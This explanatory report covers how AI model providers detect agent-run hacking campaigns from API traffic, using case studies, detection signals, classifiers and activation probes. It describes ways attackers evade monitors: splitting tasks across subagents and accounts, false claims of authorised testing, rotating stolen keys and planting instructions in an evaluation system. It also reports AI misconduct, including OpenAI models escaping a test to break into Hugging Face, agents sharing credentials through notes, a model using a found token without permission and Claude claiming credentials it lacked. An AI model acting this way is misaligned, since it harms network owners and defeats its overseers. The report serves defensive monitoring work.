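# How AI model providers can detect hacking campaigns run by AI agents from API traffic

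## What a model provider can see in API traffic

A model provider is a company that runs an AI model on its own servers and sells access to it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, are two of the largest. Many people use these models through a chat window, but businesses and programmers usually use an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers, often without a person typing them.

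A model connected to the right software can search files, write and run code, and operate other computers for hours with little supervision. Attackers now use models this way to break into networks, and some spread the work over many accounts. Because the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider receives every request the attack sends to it, and could in principle recognise the pattern and cut the attacker off. How well it can do this depends first on what the traffic contains.

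### Agents and scaffolds

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as a language model run in a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, which is a structured request to run, for example, a command, a web search or a database query. The tool's output is added to the conversation before the next step.

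The scaffold, or harness, is the software that keeps this loop going and gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. Anthropic defines it as the system that enables a model to act as an agent. The customer usually writes the scaffold and runs it on machines that the provider cannot inspect. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own". A trajectory is the full sequence of requests, tool calls and results in one agent run.

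### One run, step by step

Anthropic's *Tutorial* for developers builds a small agent that books meetings, and even this toy shows most of what crosses an API.

1. The scaffold sends a request. It contains the customer's key, the name of the model, and a message asking for a 30-minute meeting with two people on Monday, March 30, 2026 at 10am. It also contains a tool definition: the name "create_calendar_event", a one-line description, and a list of the arguments the tool accepts (title, start and end, with attendees and recurrence optional). A larger agent would normally add a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that apply to the whole run.
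2. The model answers with a tool call. This holds the tool's name, the arguments filled in from the message, and a unique ID. A code in the answer tells the scaffold that the run is waiting for a tool.
3. The scaffold runs the tool on the customer's side.
4. The scaffold sends a second request with the same tool definition, the original message, the model's tool call and, under the matching ID, the result: an event number and the status "created".
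5. The model writes a closing sentence for the user and the loop ends. In a longer task, steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model produces a final answer or something stops it.

This tutorial has no calendar. To keep the example short, the program returns a fixed reply that the event exists. The provider would have a record of a successful booking, with the customer's software as its only evidence. Anthropic similarly notes that when testing a flight-booking agent, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, even if the agent reports a booking at the end of its transcript.

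The second request repeats the first because this API is stateless. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the customer always sends the full conversation history. A request late in a run therefore usually contains the whole trajectory, which helps anyone watching for misuse. But the customer controls what that history contains. The scaffold can shorten it or start a new one, and Anthropic allows customers to include earlier "assistant" turns that Claude never wrote, a feature with many ordinary uses. The provider can check the history against its own record of the model's answers only if it has kept one, which depends on the data retention terms.

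With some APIs, the provider keeps the conversation history and the customer sends only what is new. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes a mode in which OpenAI stores each response, for 30 days by default, and the customer sends the new message with the ID of the previous response. For long agent runs, OpenAI's *WebSocket mode* holds a connection open and carries only the new items each turn, which OpenAI says makes runs of 20 or more tool calls up to roughly 40% faster. Anthropic is testing threads that also spare customers from resending the history, though these expire five minutes after the last request. When the provider holds the history, the customer cannot quietly rewrite it, but each request shows very little by itself, so a monitor has to reassemble the conversation.

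### What the provider sees

| What the provider has | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Instructions, messages, conversation history | The customer's software |
| Tool definitions and tool results | The customer's software, for tools the customer runs |
| Answers, tool calls and refusals | The provider's model and filters |
| The model's internal activations | The provider's own machines |
| Time, size and number of requests | The provider's own measurements |
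| API key and network address | The connection |
| Contact and payment details | The customer, at sign-up or purchase |
| End-user identifier | The customer, usually by choice |

The text is the most informative part of API traffic and also the part the customer controls most. For the vast majority of tool traffic, Anthropic receives a tool's definition and results but never the code behind it, so the tool's name and description are whatever the customer wrote. Anthropic runs a few tools itself, including web search, web fetching and a sandbox for running code, so it can observe what they did instead of relying on the customer's report.

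Metadata is the information about a request other than its text, and the provider measures some of it directly. The response format in Anthropic's *Create a Message* includes the number of input and output tokens (words or pieces of words), the number of web searches the server ran, and, if the request was refused, the policy category, such as "cyber". A network address is also hard to hide completely, though the one the provider sees may belong to a rented server or an intermediary. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* instructs customers using its GPT-6 Cyber model to set up an IP allowlist, a list of the addresses from which OpenAI will accept requests.

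The identity details a provider holds vary. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* for consumers lists name, email address, phone number and payment information. Some Claude users must also show an identity document and a selfie. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds these records, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. These details don't prove that the person who signed up is the one now sending requests.

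Activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes each token, are the only item on the list that an outsider cannot observe at all. Whoever hosts the model can read them. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI, 2026) describes a small classifier trained on activations. When calibrated to flag at most 5% of benign traces, it detected 93.1% of harmful chunks of agent traces, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. In one test, running the classifier on an extra processor cut the system's output by only 0.6%. The traces came from automated attack exercises and from vendors, so performance against real attackers could well be lower.

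### What stays out of sight

The provider does not have the target's logs. If an agent issues a command against a company's server, the provider sees the command and whatever text the scaffold sends back. It does not see what else the command changed, whether the company noticed, or whether the server was real.

A provider also can't see the operator's other models. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a coordinating model held the full objective and gave fragments of it to worker agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The coordinator was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone with the hardware can run unobserved. It solved none of a set of hard security exercises alone, but 36.7% to 40% of them with the workers. A provider could therefore watch the workers, which supplied most of the technical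 ability, without seeing the purpose of their work.

API traffic also does not show whether a customer has permission to attack a network. A security tester hired by a company may send the same commands as an intruder, and the contract that authorises the tester is not part of the traffic. A customer can write that it has permission, but the provider cannot confirm this from the traffic. Vetting customers in advance only partly solves the problem. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme reviews and approves particular people and projects to use its cyber models, but OpenAI states that the programme does not set the scope of an engagement. The customer has to check each proposed action against that scope.

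The provider also cannot see what happens to an answer after sending it. Code that a model wrote may go unused, fix a bug, or become part of an attack days later, launched from a machine that never contacts the API.

A model provider sees a hacking campaign much as a card-issuing bank sees fraud. The bank sees each purchase as it happens, including the amount and the merchant, but little of the fraud around it, and it can block the card. A model provider also sees part of an operation in real time and can cut off the customer. For example, OpenAI may suspend access to its cyber models once suspicious activity passes set thresholds. The provider has a clear advantage over the bank because it can read much of the work being done.

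### Keys, accounts, end users and operators

Each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies an account. The provider bills the account and can ban it. An account may have several keys for different teams or projects, and someone who steals a key can send requests that look like the owner's. An end user is a person who uses the customer's product, perhaps without knowing which model is behind it. The operator is the person or group directing the activity, and no field in a request reliably identifies them.

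These may all be the same party when a small firm uses its own software. They differ when the operator holds many accounts or is one of thousands of end users on someone else's account.

In the second case, the intermediary may be doing nothing wrong. A reseller passes its customers' requests through its own accounts, and many resellers do so with the provider's approval. OpenRouter, for example, offers more than 600 models from over 80 providers and says it has over 10 million users. Its customers can attach an identifier for each of their end users. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, the company mixes this identifier into a hashed identity (a scrambled code that hides the original) for providers that require one. A customer's requests without an identifier all share one identity.

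Suppose a homework app with 5,000 pupils buys access from OpenRouter and sends no identifiers for individual pupils. The provider receives all their requests under one hashed code. If one pupil uses the app to probe the school's network, the provider can block the code, and the other 4,999 may also lose the service. OpenRouter warns its customers about this risk.

Providers have tried to distinguish the individual end users behind a customer's account. If the customer supplies an identifier for each end user, OpenAI may suspend just one of them, after human review and warnings. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation. But OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends but does not require these identifiers, and it leaves customers to stop a blocked user from returning under a new account. Vercel, another intermediary, tells customers in *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* to send a session ID for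 people who have not signed in, so the same visitor may look like a different person the next day.

Anthropic's *User Profiles* let a platform register its end customers, with details such as country and a hash of the email address. The platform also marks whether each profile is an individual using a product or a company to which the platform resells access. Anthropic does not verify these details, so their accuracy depends on the platform's honesty and care, and an unauthorised reseller has little reason to supply true ones.

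### Requests, trajectories and campaigns

A provider also has to choose how much activity to judge at once. Judging only the newest request is quick, but a single step of an intrusion often looks like routine system administration.

Judging an agent's whole trajectory gives the provider more context, but the provider must also decide when to raise a warning. Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 transcripts of agent runs. In the harmful ones, they marked the stretch from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of its goal. In one run, the agent drafts a fraudulent email to steal passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data out at message 68. A warning at message 1 would have interrupted a conversation that still looked innocent, and a warning at message 71 would have come after the data was gone.

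The researchers tested 17 monitor set-ups. On harmful tasks that a user had split into innocuous requests, their preferred monitors scored 0.95 at separating bad runs from good ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But every set-up was poor at raising its first flag within the marked stretch of a run. A language model generated the agents' steps and the simulated tool outputs, so the exact scores may not transfer to live traffic. The timing problem will probably occur there too, because the early steps of a split-up task can be harmless by design.

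A campaign is a set of agent runs that serve one operator's offensive aim across sessions, accounts and targets. Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that scores only one transcript at a time. At modest false positive rates (the share of legitimate cases that a detector wrongly flags), it caught essentially all attacks that split the task into fragments within a single conversation. When the fragments were spread across separate accounts, it caught 20%. The monitor was a small model and the tasks were security exercises, so a stronger monitor might do better, but it would still lack the evidence in the other accounts. To use that evidence, a provider needs stateful monitoring, which judges a request together with earlier ones, and often linkage, the inference that two or more accounts belong to the same operator.

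## What counts as an offensive agent campaign

An offensive agent campaign is a set of AI agent runs that one operator directs to break into computer systems, or to steal from, damage or take control of them, without the owners' permission. The runs must also build on one another, so that later runs use the targets, passwords or access that earlier ones found.

### Telling campaigns from other misuse

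A single harmful request lacks the last feature because there is no earlier or later activity to connect it to. If someone asks a chatbot once how to get into a neighbour's router, the provider can judge the request by reading it and refuse.

Malware written with a model's help is a closer case, but it isn't an agent campaign unless the model itself takes steps against the target. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts that worked on a remote-access trojan (a program that gives an attacker control of someone else's computer) and on tools for stealing passwords. OpenAI tied the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups and banned them, but the model only wrote code, which people still had to use against someone. Many agent campaigns also include some malware writing, so a provider that finds such code should check whether an agent is using it.

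Distillation can look much like a hacking campaign in API metadata. An operator collects a huge number of a model's answers, perhaps through many accounts, and trains another model on them. This may break the provider's terms, but it doesn't involve breaking into a third party's computers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) treats distillation and cyber operations as separate kinds of harm.

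Some intrusions have no hostile operator. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the agent had carried out the whole attack. The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI models, which OpenAI was testing for hacking ability with their refusals reduced. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI models asked to look up public data broke into live systems and took records that were not public.

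The owners had not authorised any of this, but nobody had set out to attack them, so these incidents fall outside the definition. A monitor that looks at an agent's actions should still flag them. The remedy is different, though, because banning the customer does little good if the customer asked for something harmless and the model broke in on its own.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic labels the attackers it tracks with the prefix GTG, for "generative threat group", and a number. In mid-September 2025 it detected GTG-1002, which it believes with high confidence is a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

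The operators chose the targets, built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to ordinary open-source security tools. The framework split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate Claude subagents. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

After that, the humans did fairly little. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a weakness, and writing and testing an exploit, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. In another, Claude worked on a stolen database for two to six hours, and a human worked for five to twenty minutes. Humans decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials, and which data to take.

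Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, not counting building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part. He estimated in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the whole operation would have needed a team of about ten without the AI.

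The campaign left several traces in Anthropic's records. At its peak it sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person typing but ordinary for software. Anthropic's web summary of the same title (2025) first gave the rate as "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic corrected the next day. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic took as a sign that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a reader. The work continued across sessions over several days. Klein added that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday.

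Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It does not say which system flagged the activity, what threshold it crossed, or how long the campaign had been running by then. Investigators spent the next ten days working out the campaign's extent, with Claude's help, and banned accounts as they identified them. They also had to check which intrusions were real, because Claude had sometimes claimed to hold credentials that did not work. A provider's record of an attack can therefore include successes that never happened.

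### Five campaigns from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its cases fit the definition well enough to compare.

| Campaign | Operator, according to Anthropic | Known targets | Time disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group, probably in Changsha | About 50 organisations | No total given |
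| GTG-20006 | Russian state-linked espionage group | More than 20 organisations | No total given |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Many, including about 200 customers of one software company | One stolen key used for about three weeks |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking group seeking money | Roughly 30 AI companies, after earlier victims in travel and finance | About four days for the AI companies |
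| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations, with access gained to at least 14 | A month |

Anthropic does not say how it first detected any of these five cases. It is more open about some of the influence operations in the same report, one of which it began investigating after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that researches the Russian mercenary group. The report describes the attackers' actions in more detail than their requests, so some of the traces below are inferences from how each group worked.

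GTG-10007 shows continuity most clearly. A lead agent divided reconnaissance and later stages of intrusions among many subagents working in parallel. The group saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions, and reloaded them when it resumed work. A provider would probably see bursts of related conversations, with the same names and instructions recurring in sessions days apart. In another part of the operation, agents looked for unknown flaws in security products by making thousands of calls to a tool that turns finished software back into readable code, often one right after another. One such workflow found over a dozen possible flaws in a month. Another 13 agents gathered public military and government material on a schedule, including while the operators were away.

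GTG-20006 used agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, to change and rebuild it until they didn't. This would leave a repeating sequence of test results and revisions in the traffic. Scheduled jobs also renewed stolen access tokens with nobody present. People still chose each target but otherwise mostly adjusted the saved instructions that ran the workflows, so an analyst would have found little sign of a human typing at a keyboard.

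Anthropic grouped several clusters of activity as GTG-50014 because their approaches and objectives matched, although the clusters had their own tools and ways of working. That grouping is reasonable for tracking a criminal network, but under the definition used here the clusters are separate campaigns unless one operator was directing them together.

The affiliates stole AI keys from their victims and switched their own attacks to those keys. One key lasted about three weeks, and an attacker used it to compromise a French retail chain and probe an identity platform. The main clue in the provider's records would be a sudden change in how the owner's account was used. In another operation, attackers stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work.

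One of these attackers also claimed to have earned bug bounties (payments for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies it had broken into and extorted. So a real bounty payment in an account's history does not prove that the account's other work against the same company is authorised.

GTG-50020 first attacked hotel booking and financial platforms, then turned to the AI industry. It planted malicious instructions in a system that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations, which exposed the vendor's keys for several model providers. The group's software switched to these keys and continued its attacks. Later it repeated one approach that had worked against the roughly 30 AI companies, adapting it slightly each time. This repetition can help a provider detect the campaign, but only if the provider can compare the runs. The group tried more than a dozen ways to access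 an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

GTG-50029 did the most to hide in other customers' traffic. Its operator collected exposed API keys and wrote software that rotated between them, which mixed the attack with the owners' normal requests, so no single account needed to show a large jump in use. Its subagents carried out reconnaissance, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models, so some of the campaign's traffic may have gone to other companies. The operator took roughly 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party members and donors.

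### Public attack frameworks

GTG-1002 had to build its own framework, but by 2026 attackers could download public offensive frameworks, such as PentAGI, that supply much of the same scaffolding. GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 both used such frameworks, and Anthropic says that several of its 2026 cases ran on them or on modified versions.

Skill is therefore a worse guide to who is behind an attack than it used to be. A lone hacktivist and a state espionage group can now run campaigns that look similar. A provider might recognise a shared framework by the standard instructions and tool definitions in its requests. But authorised testers can download the same framework, and attackers can rewrite that text.

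### What OpenAI has reported

OpenAI's 2026 threat reports have mostly covered activity other than offensive agent campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, mainly covers scams and covert influence operations. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts that wrote comments and made images about data centres, tariffs and other subjects. OpenAI's August case, which Paganini (2026) describes in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, was also an influence operation.

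Such an operation can have one hidden operator, many accounts and months of continuous work, but it is easier to investigate from outside because its output is meant for people to see. In the June cases, OpenAI found the generated comments and cartoons on X and looked at which other accounts were sharing them. An intrusion leaves its evidence inside the victim's network, where the provider cannot look.

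The small number of intrusion cases in these reports is weak evidence about how often attackers use OpenAI's models to break into networks. At least one campaign that used ChatGPT was discovered in another way.

### Campaigns that others found first

In February 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, published research on a hacker who had used Claude to break into Mexican government networks, including those of the federal tax authority and the electoral institute. Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent, then complied and executed thousands of commands. According to Claims Journal (2026), Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says the hacker also used ChatGPT at times and stole 150 gigabytes of data between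 December 2025 and January 2026. These accounts do not mention Anthropic noticing the hacker before Gambit did.

Amazon found another case without access to any model's traffic. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. The attacker had left plans, stolen configurations and source code on a publicly accessible server, which Amazon's investigators found during routine work.

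The files showed that the attacker used models from at least two commercial providers. One model served as the main planner and tool builder, and the attacker used a second for help moving around inside particular networks. The attacker once sent the second model the full internal layout of a victim's network, with working credentials, and asked how to get into more machines. That request was very clear evidence of an intrusion, but Amazon does not name the providers or say whether either had noticed.

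This case only partly fits the definition. A single operator acted without permission, and each step clearly built on the last, but much of what Amazon describes is a model writing plans and programs for a person to use. A provider that looks only for agents attacking targets directly could miss an operation of this size.

Victims can also find campaigns, though they may struggle to identify the attacker. Hugging Face recorded over 17,000 events from its intruder and could tell that it was an autonomous agent, but SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that it took OpenAI to reveal whose models were involved. Investigators needed both the victim's network logs and the provider's model records.

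### How far outsiders can check the reports

Most of what the public knows about these campaigns comes from the companies whose models the attackers used. When Anthropic published the GTG-1002 case in November 2025, many security researchers objected that they could not check it.

Their main complaint was the lack of indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as an attacker's network addresses or tools, that others can search for in their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report had none and offered defenders nothing they could act on. The computer scientist Toby Murray (2025) wrote in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that, without these indicators, organisations could not tell whether they had also been victims. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic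 for disclosing the attacks, but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had really sped up and how often humans had to step in.

The Stack, a technology news site, quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. The site also noted that the security firm Volexity had published indicators in its own report on a suspected Chinese group using AI.

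Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, and had chosen not to release them publicly. This may well have helped those partners, but it did not help possible victims outside the group or readers trying to judge the report.

MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, has since added GTG-1002 as a campaign. The entry cites only two sources and organises their information, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

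Anthropic's 2026 report addresses part of the criticism by including network addresses, domains and malware names, and by connecting GTG-20006's attacks through hotel WiFi to a method that Microsoft had described in July. OpenAI (2025) provides similar links in a phishing case. The company said that the email address behind one ChatGPT account had also reportedly sent phishing messages. The activity overlapped with groups that the security firms Volexity and Proofpoint were already tracking. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI also confirmed it had disrupted an actor that Anthropic had flagged.

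These links make it much more likely that the attackers were real. But readers still mostly have to rely on the providers' own accounts of how much of the work the model did and how quickly they noticed, because the evidence for both is in the providers' logs.

### The campaigns nobody reports

The published cases are also a poor sample. Anthropic says it chose its 2026 cases for being notable and novel rather than typical, and it could choose only from cases it had found.

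Anthropic detected GTG-1002 because the group kept up a heavy attack. A group that worked slowly or used several providers might have avoided detection. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use Claude, since Anthropic was likely to catch it, and suggested that the group wanted to be seen. This is speculation, but if she is right, the best-documented campaign is a bad guide to attackers who want to stay hidden.

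Suppose 100 campaigns use a provider's models in a year, 60 noisy and 40 quiet. The provider catches 45 of the noisy ones and five of the quiet ones. Noisy campaigns then make up 90% of the cases in its files, but only 60% of all campaigns. Its files would be the same if it had missed 400 quiet campaigns instead of 35.

Reports of no malicious cyber activity have the same problem. Anthropic found none on its more capable Fable and Mythos models in this period, but its safeguards may have kept attackers away, or some attackers may have gone undetected.

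A provider could partly check how many campaigns it misses by searching its old records for the ones outsiders discovered and counting how many it had already flagged. For example, if outsiders found 20 campaigns and the provider had flagged eight of them, it would have missed 60% of that group. But outsiders also tend to find careless attackers, such as the one who left the FortiGate files on an open server, so the provider may miss a larger share of careful attackers' campaigns.

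## Signals that separate an intrusion from ordinary automation

To catch the quieter campaigns, a provider needs signals, which are features of the traffic that appear more often in attacks than in legitimate use. A signal's strength is its likelihood ratio, which is the share of attackers' accounts that show the feature divided by the share of legitimate accounts that show it. When a signal appears, the provider can multiply the previous odds that the account is malicious by this ratio to get the new odds.

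Suppose a provider has a million accounts and attackers run 100 of them. The table gives invented figures for three signals. A port scanner is a program that checks which services on a computer accept connections.

| Signal | Attackers' accounts | Legitimate accounts | Likelihood ratio | Flagged accounts that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs all night | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.04% |
| Uses a port scanner | 50% | 1% | 50 | 0.5% |
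| Uses a password found on one company's server to enter another's | 40% | 0.01% | 4,000 | 29% |

In this example, using a port scanner is 50 times as common among attackers as among other customers, but only about one in 200 accounts flagged for it is malicious, because attackers are so rare. Running all night is an even weaker signal. Customers use agents partly so that long jobs can continue without them, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's safeguards may mistakenly stop legitimate tasks that keep an agent running for a long time. The reused password is a much better signal, but it would miss 60 of the 100 attackers. Providers therefore combine signals into a risk score, as card issuers do.

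The ratio also depends on the comparison group. Port scanning may be far more common among attackers than among customers in general, but no more common than among professional security testers. A ratio measured on all customers will overstate how well the signal distinguishes attackers from the customers who most resemble them.

### Content of requests and tool results

An operator can lie about its purpose in a request, as GTG-1002 did when it told Claude that it was testing defences. Tool results are usually more reliable because the agent needs accurate ones to plan its next step. A result that contains employees' passwords from several unrelated companies is therefore better evidence of what the agent is doing than the operator's instructions are, though an IT contractor's agent might receive something similar.

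Much of what attackers ask AI models to do is also common in legitimate use. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse and found that 55.9% had used Claude to collect data from a local system. A coding agent does much the same when it opens the files in a project. About two-thirds of the banned accounts had used Claude to develop malware, which is a better signal because few legitimate customers outside security research need to write malware.

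### The order of actions

An intruder usually has to explore a network to find credentials, and then uses them to reach new machines, which is called lateral movement. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out that a package installation, a credential lookup and an outbound request reveal a breach only when seen as a sequence.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a hacking test to look for its answers and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had left its production classifiers off to measure the models' full ability (OpenAI, 2026).

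According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset on July 10. The next day, agents extracted secrets from one of the company's servers and began running commands there. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one small component to having administrator access across several clusters of machines.

A detector can record where each credential first appears. An administrator normally gives an agent the credentials it needs at the start, while an intruder's agent often finds them in a tool result and then uses them on another machine.

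Legitimate agents also sometimes find a credential and use it somewhere else. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated coding task in which a user with no hostile aim asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications. The model looked through a running service's settings, found its secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission.

The provider also has to connect the steps. OpenAI has a monitor that looks for agents exceeding their instructions. It checks stateless requests but cannot join them into a complete trajectory, because they have no lasting conversation identifier.

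Giving a monitor more history may not be enough. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code submissions. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

### Tempo and parallelism

Hugging Face recorded roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. That averages one every 12 seconds, a rate that no person could keep up for 60 hours but that is ordinary for software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents involved in the wider episode at about 1,200 over a week. A large software company could easily have that many coding agents at work.

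These agents' cooperation was more unusual. OpenAI had given them separate tasks in separate test environments, but they found a way to share credentials and methods by leaving one another notes. In a customer's traffic, the equivalent might be the same password appearing in conversations with no common history. Some legitimate scaffolds also pass information between agents, so the provider would need to check what the agents were sharing.

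Speed alone helps providers decide how quickly to respond more than it helps them identify attackers. If an agent can go from a first foothold to administrator access in 13 hours, a weekly review of suspicious accounts will come too late.

### Account and payment details

A provider can check some things without reading a customer's text, such as the age of the account, whether the payment card and the network address come from the same country, and whether usage has suddenly changed. New customers and travelers will fail some of these checks for innocent reasons.

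Account details can be misleading when an attacker uses a stolen key. When a GTG-50014 attacker used a victim's key, the account's age and payment details would have looked normal, so the only clue was the change in behaviour.

The significance of such a change depends on the customer. If a bakery's account has answered questions about cakes for a year, then one night starts sending definitions for network-scanning tools, that is very suspicious. The same change in a software company's account might only mean that someone has started a new project.

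The product an attacker uses seems to be a poor guide to risk. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the accounts they studied had misused Claude Code, but attackers who used only the chat interface, only the API or only coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles.

### Text classifiers

A text classifier reads a message and estimates whether it belongs to a forbidden category. OpenAI uses two tiers of classifiers for cyber misuse. A fast model first checks whether the content is about cybersecurity. If it is, a slower "safety reasoner", which is a language model, compares the response with OpenAI's policy and blocks it if it is too dangerous.

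Two tiers cost less because the expensive model reads only a small part of the traffic. If the first tier passes on 2% of a million messages, for example, the second reads 20,000. But the second tier can't catch anything the first one misses. If the first tier catches 95% of harmful messages and the second catches 90% of those, the system as a whole catches about 86%. (These figures are illustrations.)

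OpenAI tests this system on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline cases from real traffic. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the error rate on these examples will differ from the rate on ordinary requests.

A classifier's results can also add to the evidence about an account over time. When an account reaches a set threshold, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and sometimes human review. For accounts it considers high-risk, OpenAI also gives its monitors more context and makes the model refuse a broader range of requests.

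### Activation probes

A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's activations instead of its text. To build the simplest kind, developers record the activations *h* while the model processes examples labelled harmful or harmless. They then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·h + b* is high for harmful examples and low for harmless ones. A standard function converts the score to a number between 0 and 1.

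Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. But the Reflection AI classifier has a false positive rate of up to 5%, which could mean 50,000 false alarms in a million harmless runs. That rate is too high for a provider to ban everyone the classifier flags.

OpenAI deals with this by using its probes to trigger a second check. When the probes detect signs in the activations that the model may be about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the answer while another classifier examines the content, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. If the second check is right, a false alarm briefly delays a legitimate user's answer instead of blocking it.

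Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each one. Anthropic also uses probes and, according to Guru and colleagues, has expanded them to cover the behaviour that their study associated with high risk. A probe can respond to anything in the current conversation that affects the activations, but it has no access to what the same customer did in other sessions.

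### Summaries of summaries

A long agent run may contain more text than a monitor can read at once. A provider can divide the run into pieces, have a model summarise each piece, and then have a model read all the summaries together. Anthropic calls its version hierarchical summarisation. The same method can combine many sessions, so it is better suited to finding campaigns than a classifier that reads one message at a time.

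Summarising a run in pieces can also take much less computation than rereading the whole run after every message. For a run of 1,000 messages of 2,000 tokens each, rereading means processing about a billion tokens, although reusing earlier computation can reduce the work. Summarising the run once in 40 pieces, at 500 tokens a summary, and then reading the summaries takes about two million tokens.

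The drawbacks of summaries are delay and lost detail. A summary can only cover work that the agent has already done, so this method is better for investigating an account than for stopping a particular command. A summary may also leave out an important detail, such as a password that appears once in each of two sessions. If both summaries say only "the agent configured a server", they are accurate but omit the password that links the sessions.

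### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

The largest published set of evidence about these signals comes from Guru and colleagues, who studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They excluded banned accounts for which they lacked enough detail to identify the techniques in MITRE's catalogue. They summarized each remaining account's activity and extracted the techniques from the summaries, which yielded 13,873 observed actions covering 482 techniques.

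They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. With addition, someone who accidentally builds a dangerous exploit still scores above zero. The score measures how concerning a case is, but not how likely an account is to be malicious or an attack to succeed.

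Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts. Technical skill was a weak marker and had a correlation of only 0.28 with the score excluding skill. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Squaring these correlations suggests that each factor accounts for only about 7 or 8% of the variation.

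GTG-1002 had the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. The median account used 16, dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many as GTG-1002, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 differed in how much of the attack its scaffold automated. Anthropic is now developing signals to detect such automation, including cases where the AI decides which machine to move to next.

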